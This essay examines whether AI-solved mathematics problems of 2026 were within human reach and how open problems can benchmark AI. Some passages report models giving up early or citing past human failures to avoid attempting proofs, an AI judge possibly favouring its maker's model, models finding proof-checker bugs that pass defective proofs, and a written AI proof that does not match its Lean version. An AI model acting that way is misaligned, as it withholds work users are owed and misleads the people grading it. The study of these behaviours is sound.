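Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on mathematics that did not exist for the first three centuries after Fermat stated it. In 1986 Ken Ribet completed an argument that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. That conjecture dated only from the 1950s. Wiles proved enough of it to establish the theorem, with Richard Taylor's help in repairing a gap. In 1900 the theorem was therefore too hard to prove within the next fifty years, as the failures of those years confirm, but it was never beyond human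 ability.

One famous success doesn't show how often old problems are eventually solved. The lack of any confirmed case of a problem beyond human reach isn't reassuring either, because solving a problem shows that it was within reach, but no number of failures can show that it wasn't.

### Monday and Friday

Suppose an AI system proves a theorem on Monday, and on Friday a mathematician who has used no AI and heard nothing about the first proof proves it too. On Tuesday the AI's proof looks like a clear case of superhuman ability, because people had tried to prove the theorem for decades and failed. By Friday evening everyone knows that people needed only four more days, although neither the theorem nor the AI system has changed.

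Now suppose the mathematician reads the news on Tuesday and gives up. The record will then always contain an AI solution and no human one. Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might arrive in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He was worried about the field's progress, but a published solution also spoils a problem as a test of what people could have done alone.

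The Kaplan–Meier method can handle this by counting the theorem as unsolved by people up to Monday and then dropping it from the calculation. If people had been solving similar problems at a rate of 1% a year, they would have had a 63% chance of solving this one within another century.

This treatment assumes that the problems AI solves first were no closer to a human solution than the rest. They may well have been closer, because AI systems learn from human papers and might succeed first where people had already done most of the work. In that case the calculation makes human mathematicians look slower than they were.

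### A proof longer than a lifetime

A mathematician who reads ten pages of proof a day, 250 days a year, will read 100,000 pages in a 40-year career. If a theorem's shortest proof had 200,000 pages, nobody could read it all, and it is hard to see how anybody could find it without a machine.

Some theorems have shortest proofs vastly longer than their statements. If a formula gave, for a statement of any length, a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this, so any formula, however large the limits it gives, must set them too low for some theorems. The argument doesn't show that any problem mathematicians care about needs such a long proof. Proof length also depends on the axioms, since stronger ones can make some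 proofs far shorter.

Even the 200,000-page proof may be within human reach. A hundred mathematicians, reading 2,000 pages each, could together check every step in 200 working days. Mathematicians already accept something similar in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred people wrote its original proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. Whether people can "follow" such a proof depends on whether one person has to hold all of it in mind.

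De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. By this definition, an AI system could never prove a theorem that is beyond people, because its output would not count as a proof. But a Lean check would still establish that the statement follows from the axioms, which closes the problem.

Before anyone proved it, the theorem with the 200,000-page proof would have the same kind of history as the sensitivity conjecture had before its page-and-a-half proof. Each would be a list of able people who had tried and failed to find a proof.

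### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. His own best arrangement was a square grid with suitable spacing. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows.

Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. Because it was false, every attempt to prove it was certain to fail. Eighty years of failure are evidence that the counterexample was hard to find only to the extent that people were looking for one.

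The model's construction used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "definitely an intimidating construction". Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would without hesitation have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Both were judging the quality of the work, and neither was estimating how long people would have needed to produce it.

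People can follow the result. Nine mathematicians commented on it in a companion paper that also gave a streamlined human version of the proof, and others substantially improved the bound within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture. Under that conjecture, any set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers is still open.

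People could therefore follow the unit distance counterexample, but it is less clear whether they could have found it with the time and effort available to them. The number theory existed, but someone had to doubt the conjecture, know that distant field and try applying it to the problem, and apparently nobody had done all three successfully in 80 years.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes a point (x, y, z) and returns a new point, each of whose coordinates is a polynomial in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point, with a minus sign if the map also produces a mirror image. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one, which would mean that no two points land in the same place.

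The counterexample that an AI model found and that Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026 has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Checking this takes only algebra. According to Roytburg, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning to find that the result had already been checked in Lean.

Mathematicians could follow the calculation but were still dissatisfied. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the problem, said that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". For Buzzard, understanding something means that it fits in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, people had verified the counterexample before they understood it.

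Neither man's remarks settle whether people could have found it. Blind search would have been hopeless, because if each of the three polynomials has degree at most four, the map has 105 coefficients, and allowing only −1, 0 or 1 for each gives about 10⁵⁰ maps. A successful search needs an idea that rules out nearly all of them. A mathematician with an ordinary computer might have found the counterexample years ago if that idea is simple, but people might have needed many more decades if it depends on a long chain of unlikely choices. The details of the model's search would therefore be better evidence of whether people could have found the counterexample than the finished map is.

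### The M23 polynomial

A team of people working with AI found the M23 polynomial, and one member thought the human and AI reasoning were practically impossible to separate. Another member, quoted by Epoch AI, wrote that people had clearly used their own mathematical judgment in some of the most important decisions.

These statements imply that the team understood much of what it was doing, at least when it made those decisions. They don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI. The team's judgments may have been enough, given another year, or they may have been useful only because a model could carry out the work that followed. The same people can't now repeat the project without AI, because they already know the answer.

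Epoch AI introduced its "human + AI" label for problems that "would likely not have been solved without AI". This describes what people would have done, which is easy to confuse with what they could have done. A contributor had guessed that the best-suited expert would have an even chance of finding the polynomial in 3–12 months. If that was right, people could have found it with a modest amount of work, but they might still not have done so, because no such expert was spending those months on it.

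### The Riemann hypothesis

In May, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, after Claude had improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, Scientific American called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Alpöge released his proof on 20 November, which would have badly surprised a forecaster who had relied on expert opinion in August.

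Claude's own attempt history was just as misleading. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas in its first session that summer, and none worked. In the next session it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found the improved bound, but no proof. Anyone who takes failures as a sign of a solver's limits would have had to conclude that the hypothesis was out of Claude's reach as well.

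A staff member who was not a mathematician had supervised the August attempt, mostly by sending encouragement. In the successful effort, Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude through months of repeated work, though he said the model "far outpaced me near the finish line". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. That may be fair for the final stretch, but a mathematician and an AI system completed the project together, so the result doesn't show what either could have done alone.

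People do not yet understand the proof. It consists of nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean (IANS, 2026), and Alpöge published no readable paper with it. A written version has about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). At ten pages a day, it would take 24 working years to read. Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true", although the Lean and Mathlib organisations have full confidence in the proof.

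This is still not the theorem whose shortest proof is 200,000 pages long. Alpöge bets that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary, and nobody has had time to look for a short version. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks this result as the least digested of three announced that day. He expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but notes that they can at least ask a human author for help.

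His first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and symmetry. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio made a similar point, saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Human mathematicians created the ideas it combines. But few people, if any, know all of those ideas well, and the breadth required may have meant that finding this particular proof would take more time and effort than humans could realistically give it.

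### The draft of 20 November

The Monday-and-Friday case almost happened on the day Alpöge announced his proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Vakil described as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, and Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading it closely for months. Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year to polish the 940 pages before announcing it.

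If the draft had been correct, it would have been excellent evidence that the hypothesis was within human reach and could be proved in about a year. But about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. 羅 (2026) reports in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* that the thirteenth chapter, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Masullo himself said that the manuscript was nowhere near ready for submission.

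John Baez, a mathematical physicist, thinks Masullo's approach is worth understanding even if it fails. He observed that some of the AI agents assigned to repair the draft switched halfway through to Alpöge and Claude's proof. A repaired version could therefore be correct but not be evidence of what people could do unaided. What Masullo had written by 20 November is still useful evidence. If the gaps are small and he can close them with methods already in the draft, people were probably close to a proof. If the missing step needs an idea from the AI proof, the draft shows only that someone had been working hard on the problem.

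### Hindsight

Understanding a proof does not show that one would have found it. A reader of the unit distance proof knows from the start that the conjecture is false, which field supplies the tools and which construction works, none of which was known to people searching before May 2026. Those who found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the AI results had the same kind of advantage over earlier searchers.

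Quick simplification of an AI proof is weak evidence that people would have found the proof themselves, because simplification is likely whether or not they would have. Suppose people simplify 90% of the AI proofs they would have found within 20 years, and 70% of those they would not have found. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that people would have found a proof should raise that to only 56% if people simplify it, and lower it to 25% if they try and fail. These percentages are invented, but success is less informative than failure whenever most proofs of both kinds can be simplified.

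Good explanations can make the mistake worse. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians receive academic credit for "motivated explanations" as they have for new proofs. Mathematicians call a step motivated when the reader can see why somebody would take it. If every step looks natural, readers may underestimate how unnatural some steps were before anyone knew where they led.

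An unreadable proof is equally poor evidence that people could not have solved the problem, because they might have found a different proof. In his lecture on mathematics in the age of AI, Tao distinguishes a theorem's "right proof" from its first proof. People can also understand a written proof without understanding the one a computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to its Lean proof.

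### What would show that people were close

A human proof finished before its author saw the AI solution would be the best evidence that the problem was within human reach. Dated notes or drafts that already contain the main idea would be nearly as good, as would several groups converging on the same solution.

Work on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction, comes close to this. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September, Tao (2026) described a result by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, who had used a neural network to find a promising candidate for a flow that does. Otherwise, they had used AI mostly for secondary tasks, such as searching the literature. A rigorous proof was still missing, and Tao warned that it might take enormous effort. In November, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released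 a readable proof of the breakdown, written with heavy AI assistance.

The proof that Alpöge and Buckmaster released for the related Navier–Stokes equations followed one of the routes experts had expected. It starts from an approximate solution found by computer and shows that an exact one lies nearby. A known plan and a plausible candidate solution are much better signs that people were getting close than their ability to read the proof afterwards. Even here, human reach has to include the use of computers and neural networks, since nobody was attempting these calculations by hand.

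Experiments could provide more direct evidence. A company with 200 unpublished solutions could release a random half and withhold the rest for five years. If people solve 1% of such problems a year, they would solve about five of the remaining 100 in that time. At 0.1% a year, they would probably solve none. The company would have to prevent other AI systems from working on the problems, which would be difficult, and it would knowingly let mathematicians spend years on questions it had already answered.

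A cheaper experiment would be to pay specialists who had not seen a solution to work on the problem for a fixed time, then give them hints one by one. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be that the conjecture is false and the second that algebraic number theory helps. If several specialists succeeded after the first hint, their main obstacle had been believing the conjecture. If they still failed after learning the main construction, the problem probably required far more work than people could do alone.

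Neither experiment could show that a problem is beyond people. That would take a theorem about the proofs themselves, for example that every proof from the accepted axioms is too long for any group of people to read. Logicians have proved such theorems for specially constructed statements, but nobody has proved one for the Riemann hypothesis. People have already read a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, so that problem was not beyond them.

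## Using open problems to test AI systems beyond human ability

An AI researcher can test a model on an open problem without knowing whether humans could ever solve it, because it is enough that nobody has solved it yet. This makes open problems attractive for studies of easy-to-hard generalization, which train a model on problems people can label and test it on harder ones. Such a study needs a way to grade answers to the hard problems, a ranking of those problems by difficulty, and a set of problems that stays the same long enough to compare models. Researchers can grade answers to open problems, with some drawbacks, but it is much harder to rank the problems by difficulty or keep the set fixed.

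### Grading with a purpose-built program

Epoch AI grades solutions to FrontierMath: Open Problems with a separate program for each problem. This works when the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as the M23 polynomial. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model must supply an algorithm, and the program runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but not a proof.

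Most research mathematics requires a general proof, which no such program can check. Epoch accepts that its benchmark therefore leans towards concrete problems, and that AI may be especially good at those. The programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs that checked them were too unreliable.

Epoch very roughly estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable as stated, mainly because a program can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution but kept undecided ones, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

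If the estimate is right, a perfect solver would score between 60% and 90%. Unsolvable problems may also be more common among those that look hardest, because every search for something that doesn't exist fails, and failed attempts make a problem look hard. Scores could then drop at the hard end of an easy-to-hard study even if the model could handle the added difficulty.

### Grading with Lean

Lean avoids that trap by letting a model prove that a conjecture is false. But the work a Lean proof takes depends heavily on how much of the background is already in Mathlib, and OpenAI's 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture is the extreme case. The company Logical Intelligence announced a Lean version about a week after the result. Kevin Buzzard explains in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that this version proved only that the counterexample follows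 from a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. The complete version came a month later, after an OpenAI model had worked on it for three weeks and written 1.2 million lines, about half as many as Mathlib had gained in nine years.

Another AI-generated counterexample answers a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. It needed only 1,076 lines, which a model wrote within four hours. A fixed budget too small for the unit distance proof might easily be enough for this one.

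The exact statement of a problem also matters. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a complete Lean version of a one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge. The argument refutes the conjecture as Erdős literally stated it in 1946, but it guarantees fewer unit distances than OpenAI's result.

The effort needed to formalize proofs may soon matter less. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

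Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark would count a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem as a failure, even though mathematicians might accept it as a final answer. A Lean check can also be wrong, even when the formal statement is the intended one. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, warns that language models have found bugs in proof checkers that let defective proofs through.

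### Grading with referees, human or not

Referees can read any kind of argument and give credit for one that can be repaired. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, in which about 30 experts graded 39 solutions from four AI systems. At least two experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the grades ranged from essentially flawless to reject.

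The referees noticed things that a Lean check would have missed or hidden. Solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Several answers to one question borrowed phrasing from the contributor's earlier paper, sometimes line by line, without citing it. But this kind of grading is partly subjective, and the organisers need to reassemble the experts for every new system.

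AI judges are cheaper, but they disagree. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade the same answers to 82 open problems in mathematics and physics. The judges credited GPT-6 Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. The count of 15 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is made by the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol also credited Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max with only one to three solutions each, while the other judges credited them with five to seven. That could be favouritism, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have caught errors that the others missed. Without reference answers, we can't tell which from the counts.

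### First Proof and known answers

The questions in *First Proof* already have answers, because the mathematicians who contributed them had found proofs and kept them private. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in February 2026 and let anyone try them, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI said that for some problems it had submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

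For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages and recorded in advance how difficult the problem was, for example by noting how long it had taken to solve. The organisers first tried the questions on several models, none of which solved any of the ten questions the organisers kept. They also dropped two candidates that were too close to published results. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

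Failures on First Proof are much easier to interpret than failures on open problems. No system made substantial progress on its question in metric geometry, and because that question has a short human proof, the failure shows a limit of the systems. The same result on an open problem could mean that the problem is very hard, or that it has no solution of the required form. First Proof therefore provides two of the things an easy-to-hard study needs, gradable answers and estimates of difficulty. But people had already solved every question, so the set can't extend beyond human ability.

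### When a problem leaves the set

Once someone publishes a solution, a model can look it up or learn it in training. Epoch removes solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems for this reason, and so reports no percentage scores for individual systems. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest correcting for this in FrontierMath Erdős by dropping the conjectures resolved before a new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. For example, leaving out the five that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch's tests would reduce the set from 68 conjectures to 63.

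The correction also removes any conjecture that an older model solved before the new model's cutoff date, so every older model's recorded score on the remaining set is zero. The comparison can therefore show that a new model solves something new, but not that it has become worse at anything. Epoch AI's partial remedy is to presume that a later model is weaker if it fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, even though the solution may have been in the later model's training data.

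### Problems solved after the training data ends

Researchers can also take a model whose training data ends on a known date and test it on problems that people or AI systems resolved after that date, stating each problem as it stood before it was resolved. Each problem was still open when the training data ended, but the researchers now have a solution to check the model's answer against.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been resolved. For 55 of them, the published material credits an AI system, most often an OpenAI model, with the key mathematics. A newer model from the same company has in effect been exposed to the solution, so checking dates is not enough. *OpenFrontiers* therefore excludes these problems when testing that company's models.

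The exclusions leave few problems for testing. Yao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 of the resolved problems. For a model whose training data ends in June 2026, 15 of the 40 remain eligible if OpenAI made the model and 30 if Anthropic did.

Without the internet, no model solved more than seven of the 40 problems. With the live web, the best model solved 27, but almost all the successes came from attempts in which the model had fetched a published solution. For Erdős problem #152, the models failed in all 28 attempts without the live web and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it.

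These problems are probably easier than the ones still open, because somebody solved them within months of the cutoff. They also show how hard it is to rank such problems by difficulty. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions accounted for 44 of the 53 successes achieved without the live web. Yao and colleagues had rated those three the least important of the set. The models solved only one of the 21 problems rated most important, and only once. The more important problems therefore seem to be harder here, but the comparison isn't clean, because the three were included under a special rule for problems people had recently solved.

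### Telling a model that a problem is open

Whether a model fails also depends on what its prompt says about the problem. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got further with Erdős problems by hiding the fact that they were open, a method Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Scientific American reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing to people's failed attempts. In these cases the model itself uses past failures as evidence that the problem is hard, and its own failure then adds to that evidence.

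Models may learn this attitude from what people write. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical about the Riemann hypothesis at first because it had learned in training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. Messages such as "keep going" seem to have helped.

These are anecdotes, and users usually changed several things at once. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI demanded persistence but, as Boldt describes, also had independent agents pursue different approaches and check one another's work. Nobody knows how much each part contributed.

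Yao and colleagues tested persistence separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models ended most attempts within minutes, although they had three hours. When the software kept resuming the session until time ran out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four problems instead of none, GPT-6.1 Sol seven instead of two, and GPT-6 Luna two instead of none. The problem files didn't reveal that the problems were or had been open, so models can stop early without being told this. The experiment doesn't show how much worse they would do if they were told.

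Other evidence is just as indirect. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave GPT models 200 conjectures sampled from recent papers. Their first prompt asked for citations and allowed web searches, and many responses seemed to focus more on the conjecture's status than on solving it. In two later rounds they banned web searches and any discussion of the conjecture's status, and the models proposed solutions to 43 of the 118 conjectures still unresolved. But the later rounds also used stronger models, which could build on the earlier attempts.

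*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that language models internally estimate a problem's difficulty, and that shifting this estimate towards "easier" made their answers more accurate. This may explain how hiding a problem's open status from a model could help. The shift also made answers shorter, so any benefit may not come only from the model trying for longer.

Declining to claim a solution can also be the right response. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), a model tried an open problem, failed and said so, and an expert approved of its response. A model told that the same problem was easy might have invented a proof.

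In an easy-to-hard study, researchers may mistake a problem's reputation for its difficulty. Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems it seriously attempts, but gives up at once on 60% of those it identifies as open. Its measured success rate on open problems is then 8%. If it gives up more often on famous problems, its scores will fall as fame rises, even if fame is unrelated to difficulty.

### An experiment on the label

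Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the label. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) is a precedent for the design. In that study, a warning raised the number of flawed problems that Claude Opus 5 rejected from three of nine to all nine. The warning changed both the instructions and the available answers, so the researchers then tested each change separately.

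The same approach would work here with problems resolved after a model's training data ends. The prompts would be identical except for one sentence:

- no statement about the problem's status;
- "This problem was open in January 2026";
- "Somebody solved this problem in 2026."

Both statements would be true, so the experiment would not need to deceive the model. The researchers would check the answers in Lean and count how often the model claimed a proof that failed the check. In half of the attempts, the software would keep the model working until its budget ran out. If the word "open" lowered success only when the model could stop early, the label would be making the model give up sooner. If it still lowered success when the model had to use its full budget, the label would also be changing how the model works on the problem.

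Detecting a fall in success from 20% to 10% would take roughly 200 attempts per version, for example five on each of 40 problems. The model would need to solve each problem some of the time, because a problem it always fails can't show an effect. Finding enough such problems would be difficult, since the seven models in Yao and colleagues' tests together solved only eight of the 40 problems without the live web. The researchers should also leave out famous problems, which a model may recognise as open regardless of the prompt.

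### Grading four invented problems

A grader still has to rank the problems by difficulty using each one's record. Suppose a serious attempt has a 10% chance of solving a moderate problem and a 1% chance of solving a hard one, and the grader initially considers a problem equally likely to be either. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The table applies this calculation to four invented problems.

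| Problem | Age | Attempts | Partial results | Literature search | Independent attempts | Chance it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 65 years | 1 | None | None | 1 | 52% |
| Graphs | 52 years | 30, nearly all by one method | One bound, from 1991 | Two, found nothing | 5 | 62% |
| Tilings | 27 years | 25, from three fields | Special cases, by several methods | Two, found nothing | 20 | 87% |
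| Knots | 8 years | 12 | Bound improved in 2025 | One, found nothing | 10 | 72% |

Ranked by age, the sequence problem comes first and the knot problem last. Ranked by attempts, the tiling problem comes first, followed by knots, graphs and sequences, so ranking by age puts five of the six pairs in the wrong order. Age would work much better on a list where the oldest problems had also attracted the most varied attempts.

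The partial results help us judge how many attempts count as independent. People have proved special cases of the tiling problem by several methods, which shows that they approached it from different directions. The graph problem has only a single old bound, which suggests that most work on it followed one path. Given the recent progress on the knot problem, somebody may solve it soon, so it is a poor choice for a test set that has to last.

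The sequence problem shouldn't be in the test set until somebody has searched the literature, because its answer may already be in print. People may also have attempted it more than the one time on record. When AI found the counterexample to Grothendieck's question, one of Buzzard's colleagues took the counterexample's simplicity as a sign that people had not spent enough time on the problem. Buzzard had once worked hard on it for a week, but didn't tell him. Twenty unrecorded attempts like Buzzard's, if independent, would raise the sequence problem's chance of being hard from 52% to 88%, just above the tiling problem's.
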